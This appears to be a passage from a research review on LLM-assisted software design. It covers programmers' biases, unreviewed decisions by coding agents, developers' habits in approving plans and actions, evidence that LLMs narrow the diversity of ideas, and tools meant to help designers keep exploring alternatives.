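Zhou and colleagues describe cognitive biases as systematic departures from rational judgement that can lead to worse decisions. Applying some of their categories strictly requires knowing which decision was better. Familiarity preference, for instance, means favouring a familiar approach even when it performs worse. But the coders could only observe what the programmers did and said, so they could not tell how an untried alternative would have turned out.

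One programmer accepted ChatGPT's suggestion of Chart.js, a library for drawing charts, because he already had it in mind and thought it was popular. The study's coders labelled this belief confirmation, but choosing a popular library one has already considered is often sensible. The programmer with the dashboard may also have been right to avoid HTML, because if he didn't know it, he might have needed much longer than seven minutes to write the page himself. His choice would look worse if he later had to maintain code he had never read.

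The labels are therefore better evidence of how people decided (hastily, out of habit or on trust) than of whether they decided wrongly. The 56.4% is not a rate of over-reliance, and it includes a few actions with little bearing on any decision, such as thanking the LLM, which counted as a bias towards treating it as human.

The gap between actions with and without an LLM is also hard to interpret, because writing a prompt or adopting a suggestion gives researchers more to judge than scrolling through a file. Zhou and colleagues also classified the sessions using ten categories from the earlier study of developers without LLMs. On that measure, 47% of all actions were biased, compared with 46% in the earlier study, so programmers with LLMs showed about as much bias overall.

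Programmers later reversed 29.8% of the biased LLM actions, about the same as the 29.5% they reversed across all LLM actions. If the labels identified bad decisions, the difference should have been larger.

One explanation is that the labels don't identify bad decisions well, and another is that a reversal is only a rough sign of harm. Of the three categories in the table, suggester preference comes closest to over-reliance, yet programmers reversed those actions least often. Perhaps the suggestions were good, or people who don't question a suggestion rarely discover what is wrong with it. We can't tell which from the reversal rate alone.

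Fixation had the highest reversal rate, but there is reason for caution here too. Someone who holds a mistaken assumption until it fails will nearly always have something to undo. The programmer with the wrong file path repeated one mistake several times, so a few such episodes could account for much of the total of 33. A difference this large would arise by chance less than once in 100 tests of a single category, but the researchers observed 13 categories, so the chance of at least one such result is closer to one in ten.

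Fixation in this study also includes people who held on to their own ideas, such as the programmer with the wrong file path, who clung to her theory about the environment. We therefore can't tell from the 43.4% how often people stayed too close to something the LLM had suggested.

### Decisions that nobody asked for

Pair 14 knew they were leaving the choice of a framework to the LLM, but a developer who asks a coding agent for a new feature may not know which choices the request involves. Many agents now offer a plan mode, in which the agent reads the relevant files, traces how data moves through the program, and drafts a plan of what to change and where. The developer can revise or approve the plan before the agent writes the code.

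The agent has to fill in whatever the request and the plan leave open. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at the researchers' own company. One described a plan for a journey from X to Y with a break at T. The agent programmed exactly that, but the developer thought a good program would also let the user set the length of the break. Another said an agent would make an important technical decision in one part of a project, forget it hours later and decide differently in another part.

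Gaps can also occur in parts of the software that users never see. In *Context Before Code* (2026), an account of building two systems with AI-generated code, the code usually lacked background processing and role checks (limits on what each kind of user may do) unless the prompt asked for them. In the bicycle app, an agent might build a review feature that otherwise works but lets anyone delete other people's reviews.

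Konrad and colleagues argue that coding agents now make architectural decisions that nobody reviews, which they call "vibe architecting". They also got structurally different systems for the same task by changing only the wording of the prompt, according to *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both* (2026). A developer may therefore be choosing an architecture through the wording of a prompt without realising it.

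Unreviewed decisions can still be good, and the evidence of harm is mixed. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites a study that found no change in the number of architectural smells, which are warning signs of poor structure, after Java projects adopted agents. It also cites research in which agents' code lost its structure faster than people's code did over long series of changes. Counting smells would not detect well-structured software that suits the wrong product, which is the kind of mistake a designer would most want to catch.

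Developers' judgement matters most when they know something that the agent can't find in the code. Felder and colleagues interviewed ten practitioners about agents' plans. One described a plan that relied on a connection that a network restriction blocked, and the restriction was recorded only deep in another team's wiki. Another said that some constraints existed only "in someone's head". The plans did not show which of their premises were guesses, so a reader could not easily tell where such knowledge was needed. Felder and colleagues' tool, Waypoint, marks these premises, and the tool in *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) records each design decision.

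### Developers who keep control

Some developers leave very few design decisions to an agent. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, observed 13 developers for 45 minutes each and surveyed another 99, all with at least three years of professional experience. All 11 of the observed developers who were building something new kept control of the design. Eight wrote the plan themselves, one had the agent polish a plan he had written, and two revised the agent's draft. Two developers worked with agents to write plans of about 70 steps, but never let the agent carry out more than six steps at once.

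Thirteen survey respondents called agents suitable for high-level plans such as the design of a project, and 23 called them unsuitable. Nobody thought that an agent could replace human decision-making, and 12 people explicitly said that it couldn't. Some of those who planned with agents used them to talk through a problem or challenge a proposal, but made the decisions themselves.

Developers checked an agent's code more closely when they knew the field well. The nine who let an agent write code in their own area of expertise reviewed every change. Three others, working outside their expertise, did not necessarily read the code, but they watched the agent's decisions and tested the results. This may be a reasonable way to divide effort, since people learn less from reading unfamiliar code. But it also means that they look least closely at the code where they would have the most trouble spotting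 a bad choice.

These developers were probably more careful than most. The researchers sought experienced people and recruited nearly all of those they observed through their own networks, and these developers knew they were being watched. The researchers also emailed a survey to 4,141 GitHub users who had shown interest in AI projects, and about 6% replied. The study is good evidence that experienced developers can keep control of a design while using agents, but it doesn't reliably show how many usually do.

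### Reading the plan

Felder and colleagues' interviews are less reassuring. Six of the ten practitioners skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them or accepted them without checking. One read at most a page before accepting. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand. Another said that repeated requests for confirmation had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

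A developer can have good reasons for skimming a plan. One practitioner spent less than five minutes on a plan but then read the resulting code line by line. Others only half understood a plan but accepted it because they could easily undo the change or expected to inspect the result. But postponing the check can waste time. The practitioner who stopped after a page estimated that reading one skipped section would have saved 30 minutes when the software went live.

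Other developers check the code less because they have read the plan. Five of Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done. One of Felder and colleagues' practitioners barely reviewed finished code for the same reason. But another practitioner had seen an agent explain the requirements correctly and then leave some of them out of the program. In a team, a mistake could get through if the person who reads the plan expects somebody else to check the code, and the person who reads the code assumes that the plan was sound.

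Approval rates don't measure how carefully people read. Felder and colleagues cite one company's system in which engineers approved 82% of the plans its agent produced. The plans may have been good, or the engineers may have approved them without reading closely.

Some developers do most of their designing while writing the plan. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) describes developers who built plans with agents to expose assumptions and missing details, sometimes by comparing several agents' proposals. One developer solved many problems "before any code was written". These developers read critically because they were still deciding what they wanted.

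Plans that developers save with their code could show what a reviewer sees. Abubakar, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools*, searched 36,710 open-source projects for these plan files in May 2026. They found 85 in only ten projects, 66 of them in one project.

Implementation steps were the most common content, appearing in 54 plan files, followed by the files to change (46) and the tests to run (40). Only 21 plan files had a recognisable section on design constraints and decisions, and none of the plans was mainly about clarifying requirements or exploring possible designs. A reader of such a plan can easily check whether the agent will edit the right files, but may have to work out which design the steps assume.

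So few files, mostly from one project, can't represent how developers plan in general. Most plans probably stay on developers' own computers, and the researchers searched only the folders that three agent tools use. Developers may also have explored the design in a chat before the agent wrote the plan. Seventy-eight of the 85 files each appeared in only one commit (a saved set of changes), so there is no public trace of revisions, but their owners may have edited them before saving.

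### Approving the agent's actions

While it works, an agent may also ask permission to run a command, open a file or change a setting. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers in August and September 2026 how they handled seven types of action. About half (105) said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, but 64 of these (61%) often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Among the other developers the figure was 67%, and the difference could easily be chance.

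The 61% is less alarming than it sounds. It includes any developer who often approved even one of the seven types of action without close review, and for any single type the share of all respondents ranged from 21% to 36%. Approving a familiar, harmless command without much thought is sensible, and Wu and colleagues treat the answers as reports of habits, not mistakes. Most of these actions also aren't design decisions. Approving internet access does not commit anyone to a data model, although approving a database change might.

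Half of the developers agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Those who gave agents more freedom in planning and architecture also more often approved actions without close review, across all seven types of action. They don't seem to make up for delegating more of the design by watching the agent more closely. However, only 34% gave agents a high degree of freedom in planning, the lowest share for any of the 11 activities in the survey.

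These findings all rely on developers' own reports, and some may have claimed to be more careful than they are. Wu and colleagues also found that developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70%) than those who had not (43%). The link remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could have led them both to hear of more problems and to approve more actions.

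Developers who approve code they don't understand may also become less able to judge the next decision. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a study by Balepur and colleagues in which coding agents helped people complete a first task but left them understanding the code less well. Most of the advantage disappeared when they had to extend the program without the agent. A developer in that position may be right to leave the next decision to the agent, because they no longer know the program well enough to make a better one.

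## Does working with an LLM widen or narrow the range of designs?

An LLM can give a pair of designers more ideas than they would have had on their own and still make their design more like other people's. The pair will notice only the extra ideas, because they don't see what other people designed with the same LLM. Researchers therefore study separately how many ideas one person or team considers and how much the results differ between people or teams.

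### More ideas each, fewer altogether

Suppose four pairs each have to decide how the bicycle app will know whether a bike park is full. Without an LLM, each pair thinks of two ways. The first pair considers counting pins and asking riders to report, the second considers rider reports and sensors in the racks, the third considers pins and cameras, and the fourth considers sensors and a daily count by campus staff. Together, the four pairs have considered five ways.

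Suppose instead that each pair asks the same LLM, which always lists pins, rider reports and sensors. Each pair considers three ways, one more than before, but the four pairs together consider only those three, and none of them thinks of cameras or campus staff.

The group loses ideas here because the LLM's list replaced the pairs' own ideas. If each pair had written down its two ideas before reading the list, it would have considered three or four, and the group would still have had all five. Even then, the finished designs could become more alike if every pair chose the option at the top of the LLM's list.

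*Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which people who used ChatGPT each came up with more ideas. However, the group's ideas became more alike because ChatGPT suggested similar things to different people.

Whether a narrower range of designs matters depends on who needs the variety. A university that wants one bicycle app loses little if its design resembles others. A company that asks several teams for competing proposals has more to lose, because it will build only the best one. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) make this argument about new products in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*. Poor ideas do little harm because they can be discarded, so a varied set with a few outstanding ideas is worth more than a uniformly decent one.

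One study compared product ideas from students on a design course with ideas from GPT-4, measuring quality by potential customers' willingness to buy. GPT-4's ideas were less varied, but they were better on average and seven times as likely to rank in the top tenth. A narrower set of ideas can still contain most of the best ones if its average quality is high enough.

### Twenty programmers, with and without Copilot

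The experiment by Saghi and colleagues is the closest controlled test of both questions in software. Twenty students, 19 of them graduate students, programmed alone. Each solved two tasks with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that ran GPT-4.1, and two different tasks without it, which produced 40 solutions in each condition.

Half of the solutions were to algorithmic tasks, which limited running time or memory. The other half were to system design tasks, which asked for an application or feature, such as a calendar that handles scheduling conflicts. Participants wrote each solution in a single Python file. The researchers suggested 15 minutes per task but let people take longer.

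Copilot normally offers to complete code as a person types. In pilot sessions, it often supplied a complete or nearly complete solution before participants could think about the problem, which frustrated them. The researchers therefore turned autocompletion off, so participants got help only when they typed a request in Copilot's chat. Developers who leave autocompletion on may come up with fewer ideas of their own than these participants did.

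People generated ideas less often with Copilot and spent less time doing so. Idea generation was the only stage of the work that differed reliably between the conditions. All 20 participants generated ideas without Copilot, and 18 did with it. Participants also finished faster with Copilot, taking about 14 minutes per task instead of 18. One described being tempted to ask for an answer and said that brains usually take "the path of least resistance".

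People also had far fewer moments of insight with Copilot, and a difference of this size would almost never arise by chance. The researchers counted an insight when someone was stuck, suddenly saw the answer and felt pleased. An LLM that stops people from getting stuck will lower this count even if their ideas are equally good. The lower count therefore doesn't show that the solutions were less inventive, though it may still matter because people probably learn something by getting unstuck.

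The solutions were more often correct:

| | Correct | Partly correct | Incorrect | Ran without errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without Copilot | 18 | 11 | 11 | 19 |
| With Copilot | 32 | 1 | 7 | 35 |

Two raters judged whether the underlying idea was valid, even if the code did not run. If we count the partly correct solutions, the totals are much closer, at 29 without Copilot and 33 with it. According to Saghi and colleagues, most people with a partly correct solution had understood the problem but could not remember the Python they needed. They could not look it up because the researchers barred web searches and documentation in both conditions. Programmers without an LLM can normally use both, so the experiment probably overstates how much Copilot improved correctness.

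### How far apart were the solutions?

Saghi and colleagues used the embeddings and cosines described earlier to measure the distance between solutions to the same question in the same condition. The distance is 1 minus the cosine, so two solutions with the same embedding are 0 apart. Each solution's score is its average distance from the others. If the distances between three solutions are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, their scores are 0.15, 0.20 and 0.25, and the average score is 0.20.

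For algorithmic tasks, the average distance between solutions was 44.9% smaller with Copilot. To check whether chance could explain this, the researchers shuffled the labels "with Copilot" and "without Copilot" among the solutions to each question 1,000 times. Only about five of the shuffles produced a difference this large. They also varied the analysis one choice at a time, and the solutions were closer together with Copilot in every version.

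But the 44.9% rests on very few solutions. The researchers assigned questions at random, so some questions had many solutions in one condition and hardly any in the other. Their table of distinct ideas implies that one algorithmic question had seven solutions without Copilot and one with it, and another had one without and 11 with. Distance between solutions can't be measured when there is only one, so only the other two questions allow a direct comparison.

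On one of these questions, the average distance between solutions fell from 0.361 without Copilot to 0.231 with it. Only four people had attempted that question without Copilot and two with it, so the second figure is the distance between just two solutions. On the other question, the distance fell from 0.223 to 0.112, with eight people working without Copilot and six with it. The comparison leaves out incorrect solutions, so it may cover even fewer people. It would be unwise to expect a reduction of about 45% elsewhere.

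The form of the solutions may explain part of the difference. Seven of the 40 solutions without Copilot were pseudocode or plain English, and another 14 were unfinished or contained errors. With Copilot, 35 ran without errors and none was in plain English. A mixture of outlines and finished programs will probably look more varied than finished programs alone, even if people had the same ideas. Leaving out the incorrect solutions doesn't remove this problem, because the partly correct ones stayed in, and 11 of those 12 came from people without Copilot.

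For system design tasks, the average distance was 15% larger with Copilot, but a difference this large could easily be chance (p = 0.324). Solutions were more varied with Copilot on two questions and less varied on the other two. When measured by distance from the centre of their group, the solutions without Copilot were slightly more spread out. The experiment could have missed a moderate effect in either direction, so it doesn't show whether Copilot made these designs more or less varied, and Saghi and colleagues' conclusion that they "remained as varied" is too strong.

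The researchers report 18 distinct main ideas in each condition in their text, but 20 without Copilot and 19 with it in their table. In the table, people had nine main ideas without Copilot and six with it for algorithms, and 11 without and 13 with it for system design. None of these differences is statistically significant, but they run in the same directions as the distances, and they depend on what people were trying to do, not on how they wrote it down.

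Convergence is not necessarily bad in algorithmic tasks. If a question sets a strict limit on running time, there may be only one or two good methods, and people who all find the standard one have done well. A team has more reason to worry if everyone settles on the same data model for an app that could be organised in several sensible ways.

### Who has the idea?

Saghi and colleagues also interviewed the participants and found four ways of working with Copilot, which they named after the LLM's role in each.

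| Mode | People | What they left to the LLM | Moments of insight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implementer | 8 | Writing the code for their own ideas | 49 |
| Verifier | 4 | Testing and debugging their own solutions | At least 16 |
| Copilot | 5 | Help at every stage, from explaining the task to writing the code | 7 |
| Brainstormer | 3 | The idea and the code, which they then checked closely | 4 |

People who came up with the idea themselves had about six moments of insight each if they used the LLM as an implementer, and at least four if they used it as a verifier. The others had fewer than two. The implementer mode had the highest ratio of distinct ideas (0.72), followed by the copilot mode (0.66) and the brainstormer mode (0.42). How much of the thinking people did themselves seems to have mattered more than how often they used the LLM.

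But the participants chose how to work, and some fell back on the copilot mode because they were struggling and would probably have had fewer ideas in any mode. One admitted dropping a creative idea because it would have taken too much effort. Only three people used the brainstormer mode, so one inventive person could have changed the result. The researchers present the pattern as a hypothesis to test.

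Dividing the work this way is also easier in programming than in design. A programmer can choose a method and leave the code to the LLM. A pair designing the bicycle app can ask the LLM to draw up tables they have already decided on, but they have less to hand over because most of design is making decisions.

Some participants wanted to keep their own ideas but found it difficult. They asked the LLM for help with brainstorming or for an outline, and got a complete solution. Several said that reshaping a nearly finished solution to fit their own idea was harder than accepting it. If many people accept solutions for this reason, their work will probably converge even though they started with different ideas.

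### Groups that brainstorm with a bot

The programmers worked alone, so nobody else could contribute ideas they had missed. *Supporting Brainstorming Activities with Bots in Software Engineering Education* (Farah, La Scala and colleagues, 2025) studied groups instead. The researchers divided 24 undergraduates into seven groups. Each group brainstormed on four tasks for a course project in front-end development, which means building the part of software that users see. LLM-powered bots took part in two of each group's tasks.

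The students proposed significantly fewer ideas when bots took part. They also felt significantly less authorship of the ideas they selected for implementation, and less responsibility for them. This could matter later in a project, when somebody has to defend an idea or notice that it isn't working. But the students may have been right to feel less like authors if a bot had supplied the idea.

When people propose fewer ideas, their group does not always have fewer to choose from, because the bot adds its own. A larger experiment by an overlapping team, *When AI Joins the Brainstorm* (La Scala, Berney and colleagues, 2025), shows how the number of ideas people propose can differ from the number available to the group. It studied 96 students who were designing digital products in groups of up to five. For 15 minutes, each group posted short, anonymous ideas to a shared board. In some groups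 everyone saw each idea immediately, and in others only at the end of each round. Half of the conditions included an AI peer, which ran on GPT-4o and posted ideas labelled as its own.

When ideas appeared immediately, students with the AI peer posted fewer ideas of their own. The drop was 0.61 standard deviations, although the plausible range runs from 0.07 to 1.22. The AI peer posted one idea for every three from the students, so a group with it could have posted a quarter fewer ideas than a group without it and still had as many on the board. When students saw ideas only between rounds, the AI peer did not clearly change how many they posted. La Scala and colleagues think that ideas arriving mid-session interrupted the students' own thinking.

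The raters scored the AI peer's ideas as more original than the students', averaging 0.64 against 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1. Seeing the AI peer's ideas did not make the students' own ideas more original. If anything, it made them slightly less so, but the evidence for this is weak. The students still rated the experience more highly with the AI peer, so their satisfaction was a poor guide to how many ideas they had.

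This is limited evidence because each condition had its own classroom, and anything unusual about one room would look like an effect of the condition. Members of a group also influence each other, but the researchers analysed students as if they had worked separately, which tends to make results look more certain than they are. Neither brainstorming study reports whether different groups ended up with similar ideas, so both are evidence about what people contribute and only indirect evidence about how far groups converge.

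### What the wider research finds

*Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combines the results of 28 studies with 8,214 participants. It measures effects in Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size. People with generative AI produced modestly more creative work than people without it (g = 0.27), but their ideas were less diverse (g = −0.863). If diversity follows a bell curve, a typical result with AI is less diverse than about four in five results without it.

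The estimate for diversity comes from only six observations in four studies, with 1,017 participants. The true average could plausibly lie anywhere between −1.33 and −0.40. A clear loss of diversity remains whichever observation is removed, with estimates from −0.66 to −0.95.

It is unclear whether the result applies to software design, because the six observations concern stories, research proposals and business concepts. The effect also varies between settings, with a true standard deviation that Holzner and colleagues estimate at about 0.56. If it follows a bell curve, roughly one setting in 16 would show no loss of diversity. Software design could be one of these, but we would need evidence to think so.

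The gain in creativity may also be smaller for professional designers, because it came mainly from laypeople (0.65), while people from universities and businesses gained nothing on average. Overall, the results still match the bicycle example, in which each person does somewhat better but the group produces a narrower range of designs. The image generator Midjourney probably also reduced variety in the experiment described earlier, but that experiment measured variety within each person's sketches rather than across the group.

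### Why separate chats return similar ideas

People who ask the same LLM for help often get similar suggestions, even though its replies vary. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026) examine why in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*. They asked 99 people to come up with ten ideas each for fitness products, one at a time, and asked GPT-4o to do the same in 99 separate sessions. They sorted every idea by the kind of fitness it concerned, the need it met and the form of the product, which gave 810 possible combinations. The people's ideas covered 208 of these and GPT-4o's covered 89.

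Within a session, people and the LLM both stayed fairly close to their earlier ideas. Each new idea opened up about one new category out of a possible three (1.020 for people and 1.023 for the LLM). But the LLM's first ideas varied less from session to session. The first ideas of ten people covered about 14 categories on average, while those from ten LLM sessions covered fewer than nine.

Deng and colleagues attribute this to how knowledge is spread among people. Each person knows a small, distinctive part of what there is to know, so a birdwatcher might propose a hiking app that follows bird migrations, and a software engineer might turn exercise into a game. Training an LLM merges the writing of millions of people into one model, and every session starts from that model. Further training towards the answers people prefer on average probably narrows the starting point again.

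Some designers use two chats to get different replies, as pair 6 did. Deng and colleagues' results suggest that a second chat adds less variety than a second person, because both chats start with much the same ideas. A partner who thinks before prompting may add more variety.

Researchers disagree about whether newer models produce more diverse ideas. Deng and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.6 Sol, a more recent model, and its first ideas were even more alike, covering about four categories across ten sessions. Terwiesch and colleagues found that recent models produced more diverse ideas than older ones, though still less diverse than people's. The two studies used different products, and Terwiesch and colleagues measured the distance between ideas in a whole set, whereas Deng and colleagues separated the first idea from those that followed. A newer model could produce a more varied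 list and still begin every list with the same kind of idea, in which case a designer who reads only the first suggestion would not see the improvement.

Using a different company's model may not widen the range of designs much. Carichon, Sharma and colleagues (*IDEAFix*, 2026) gave 81 design briefs to five models from different companies, using 25 prompts. Some simple prompts made the ideas more original, but the models' outputs remained alike. Terwiesch and colleagues got more variety by pooling ideas from several companies' models. The models therefore aren't interchangeable, but their ideas overlap more than one would expect from independent designers.

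Some of the similarity between LLM ideas is only in the wording. In an example from Deng and colleagues, LLM ideas for a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope had a cosine similarity of 0.71 because both descriptions mentioned sensors, tracking and an app. Two people's suggestions to eat more fruit scored 0.37 because the two people phrased them differently. The gap in diversity between people and the LLM was two to three times as large when the researchers measured it with embeddings as when they used categories of meaning.

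Saghi and colleagues also used embeddings, so the same problem may affect their 44.9% figure. Code that Copilot writes for two people will tend to have similar names and layout, and the embeddings may reflect this even when the methods differ. But the number of distinct algorithm ideas they counted also fell, from nine to six, which suggests that some of the convergence was real.

### Why design might be different

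Saghi and colleagues did not find that system designs converged, although one would expect them to if LLMs give different people similar suggestions. There are several possible reasons for this result.

Their own explanation is that design tasks are more open. There are few good ways to meet a strict limit on running time, and an LLM will usually suggest the best-known one. A calendar application can reasonably have many different features and structures, so people make more varied requests and get more varied replies. If this is right, the LLM narrows people's work most on tasks that already had few good solutions.

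People may also have kept more of the design decisions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) argues that the choices developers keep remain diverse, while the choices they hand to an LLM converge on common defaults. Its example is the number 42, which programmers often use when a program needs an arbitrary starting number for its random choices. The number became much more common in entries to contests on Kaggle, a site where people compete to build predictive models, but the overall strategies stayed about as diverse as before. However, competition gives people a reason to try something different. The essay's argument implies more convergence in routine work, where people have no such reason and may hand over the strategy as well.

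By this account, Saghi and colleagues' result might not hold for people who delegate more. Their participants had to ask for every suggestion and often arrived with an idea. A developer who asks a coding agent for a whole feature lets it choose the data model, the libraries and the structure, and one would expect those choices to converge.

The small sample is a simpler explanation, and probably the right one, for why the four questions disagree. Each condition had 20 solutions to system design tasks, divided among the four. On two questions, only two or three people had used Copilot. With so few solutions, one unusual program can change whether a question appears to show more or less variety.

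The tasks also took only about 15 minutes and a single file, so participants didn't have to choose between one server program and many small functions, or plan for a second university. Such decisions make systems differ in the long run, and an early suggestion has more time to influence them over weeks of work. Short tasks could therefore miss convergence that appears only later, as people build on the same first proposal.

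Even with longer tasks, embeddings might not reflect how much designs differ. Suppose two teams store bicycle reviews in the same three tables, but one writes the program with long comments and the other splits it into many small functions. The embeddings could be far apart although the architecture is the same. They could also be close together when the designs differ. Two programs may be almost identical line by line, except that one keeps each rider's location on the phone and the other sends it to a server. That is a large difference in design, especially to anyone worried about privacy.

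The bicycle-parking study can't fill this gap, because Jackson and colleagues compared each design with the brief and didn't measure how similar the 18 designs were to each other.

Some practitioners surveyed by Wang and colleagues had a different impression. They said that LLMs inspired new solutions and made the choice of technologies in software design more diverse by helping people get past their unfamiliarity with a technology. This is plausible for each individual. A developer who has only built iPhone apps may hear about React Native from an LLM, as pair 14 did, and so gain an option. But if the LLM recommends React Native to every team that wants an app for both iPhone and Android, the teams will use fewer frameworks between them, even though each will report that the LLM widened its choice.

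## What helps designers keep exploring?

In their paper on creativity, Jackson and colleagues recommend that designers who use an LLM compare several alternatives before choosing one, write broad prompts with little context when looking for new ideas, and perhaps limit the time spent on each exchange. They based this advice on watching the 18 pairs and did not test it. Other researchers have tested a related habit, thinking before prompting, and have built tools that show designers more options or ask them more questions. Nearly all of these tests involved people working alone.

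### Think before prompting

Designers who form their own idea first have something to compare with the LLM's answer, so they should be less likely to anchor on it. Of all the habits, this one has the best evidence, which comes from *Timing Matters*. In that experiment, people listed arguments for a health claim, using an LLM either from the start or only after thinking alone.

The people who started alone ended up with ideas less like the LLM's, partly because they had written at least three ideas before seeing any of the LLM's. This suggests that people keep ideas they have already written down, but it doesn't show that these participants thought more independently once they had the LLM.

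They also produced more ideas, 5.6 on average against 3.9, although the difference falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.063). But they spent about 12 minutes on the task, while the other group spent under ten. At the other group's pace, the extra time would account for about half of the difference.

People who started alone felt more confident in their creativity (5.3 against 4.6 on a seven-point scale) and had a stronger sense of authorship over the result (5.0 against 4.0). The researchers did not judge how good the ideas were, and they told participants not to worry about whether the ideas were factual. The experiment therefore suggests that thinking alone first helps people keep their own ideas, but it doesn't show that those ideas are better.

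The habit may also work less well in software design. Someone listing arguments can keep their own and add the LLM's, but two designers need a single data model, and they may drop their rough draft when they see a more polished one from the LLM.

It is unclear how long people should think before they ask an LLM for ideas. *Timing Matters* describes older research in which early or repeated exposure to examples made people more creative, and other research in which seeing other people's ideas during brainstorming led to less variety. Studies of LLMs don't help much, because in most of them only the LLM generates ideas. *A Review of LLM-Assisted Ideation* (2025) found this in 46 of the 61 studies it covers.

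### Ask for several options, and start broadly

Designers can also avoid settling on the first proposal by asking for several, but the model may not compare them. In *Beyond Code Generation* (Zamfirescu-Pereira, Jun and colleagues, 2025), five students built small interactive programs with ChatGPT or Claude over six weeks. The assistants gave either a single solution or a list of solutions without weighing them against each other. Designers should probably also ask what each option would make easier or harder later.

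Steven Dow and colleagues reported in 2010, long before LLMs, that developing prototypes in parallel led to better and more varied designs. But options from one LLM may resemble each other more than prototypes that people make themselves do. In the drawing experiment, people who used Midjourney still fixated even though they saw four images at a time. Designers might get more variety by specifying how the options should differ, for example by asking for one version of the bicycle app with user accounts and one without. Nobody has tested this with software designers.

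Opening with a broad prompt addresses a different problem, that an LLM tends to stay close to a detailed brief. The evidence is thin, since only one of the bicycle pairs, pair 12, used broad prompts that left out the requirements, and the experiments on "might" and "shall" tested how a brief affects people, not LLMs. Still, designers can easily begin with the goal, note anything useful, and then add the requirements to check the result. Once they paste the requirements into a chat, the text influences every later reply. The main drawback of starting with a broad prompt is that they have to remove suggestions that don't belong.

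### Set a limit, and prompt separately

Jackson and colleagues tentatively recommend a time limit to prevent digressions. After their study of students, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues had 11 people test a new design tool, and the results show why a limit might help. Once participants had a working program, they made one small change after another, sometimes for more than 20 minutes. Many kept adjusting colours, text and the positions of items. They usually reconsidered their approach only when they hit a bug they couldn't fix or had what they wanted.

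A strict limit could also cut short a useful check, such as pair 2's walk through the requirements. When a repair keeps failing, as with pair 18's diagram, limiting the number of attempts may work better. For example, two designers could agree to draw a diagram by hand after three invalid versions.

Partners can also prompt separately and then compare replies, so that they don't both anchor on the same one. Pair 6 did this, but no study has compared it with sharing a chat. Since separate chats often start from similar ideas, each partner should probably write down an idea before prompting. They should also compare replies before either partner asks for anything that builds on those replies, so that context drift doesn't leave them with two designs they can't combine.

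### Pail: showing the unstated decisions

Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues built a programming tool called Pail to show designers alternatives without their having to ask. Beside the chat, the code and the running program, a design panel has separate lists of questions about the program's goals and users, requirements the person has confirmed, decisions the LLM made without asking, and definitions of project terms. Each item comes with a reason and two or three alternatives.

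One participant was making a game for a six-year-old. The panel showed the question of which themes would appeal to the child and listed animals, superheroes and fantasy worlds as possible answers, with a note that fantasy worlds would stimulate the imagination but might distract from the lesson. Clicking "Try" beside an option changed the program, and "Revert" changed it back.

The list of unstated decisions is the most relevant to software design. In the bicycle app, it might include the decision to attach photographs to reviews, along with the alternative of attaching them to bike parks. Designers would then see the choice before they had built anything that depends on it.

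Five academics and six professionals tested Pail, thinking aloud while making things such as a game that teaches reading or a simulation of medical overtesting. All of them found at least one alternative that they had not considered and that influenced their work, and ten found the panel useful. But the study had no comparison group, and the researchers encouraged participants to use Pail's features and suggested when. The results show that the panel can supply new options, but not that people explore more with Pail than with an ordinary chat assistant.

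Most participants looked for alternatives only when they were stuck. Three who quickly formed a clear vision for a task rarely looked for any while they pursued it. Three participants, including one from that group, relied almost entirely on the panel's options when making rapid changes, and one of them explained that answering multiple-choice questions was easier than writing messages. They saw more than one option, but the LLM had generated most of them, so the panel may have anchored these participants too.

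Pail also gave people too much to read. One click on "Try" could change the code, the chat and the panel at once, and nearly every participant complained of overload. One said of the questions, "I'm not gonna read it every time". Participants made little use of the reasons and trade-offs because trying an option was easier than judging whether its explanation was sound. They were most willing to answer questions about users when the program wasn't changing at the same time. Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues point out that a tool could use this by refusing to write code until the person had considered the design, an idea they find both compelling and concerning.

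Pail did make it easy to start again. Participants treated each version as a disposable sketch and showed little attachment to it, which removes one reason to keep a first proposal. However, the programs were small enough for the LLM to read in full and rewrite quickly. Replacing the data model of an app that several people are building would take much longer.

### Choosing an idea before making anything

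A tool can also keep the LLM from producing a finished result until the person has chosen an idea. HAICo, the poster-making tool that Wen and colleagues compared with ChatGPT, has separate modes for finding ideas and refining them. Someone who wants a poster about spending less time on phones first gets a grid of cards, each with a short description of an idea. One card used the "Interrupting Cow" joke, because the researchers had told the LLM to draw on distant subjects such as mythology, history and internet culture. People can also add their own cards.

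After choosing a card, the person generates an image and switches to refining it. If they ask for a vague change, HAICo breaks it into named settings with several options for each. They can return to the grid at any time without losing their work.

People made more novel and varied images with HAICo than with ChatGPT. HAICo has separate modes for generating and choosing, but its instructions to the LLM also differ from ChatGPT's. In a separate test, the LLM's ideas were significantly less diverse without the instruction to connect distant subjects. The separate modes may therefore explain only part of the difference between the tools' results.

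Software designers could use the same separation without the distant subjects, since an analogy with a cow joke is less likely to help with a data model. The bicycle pairs, for example, could have asked an LLM to list ways to find out whether a bike park is full, added their own, and chosen one before asking for any database tables.

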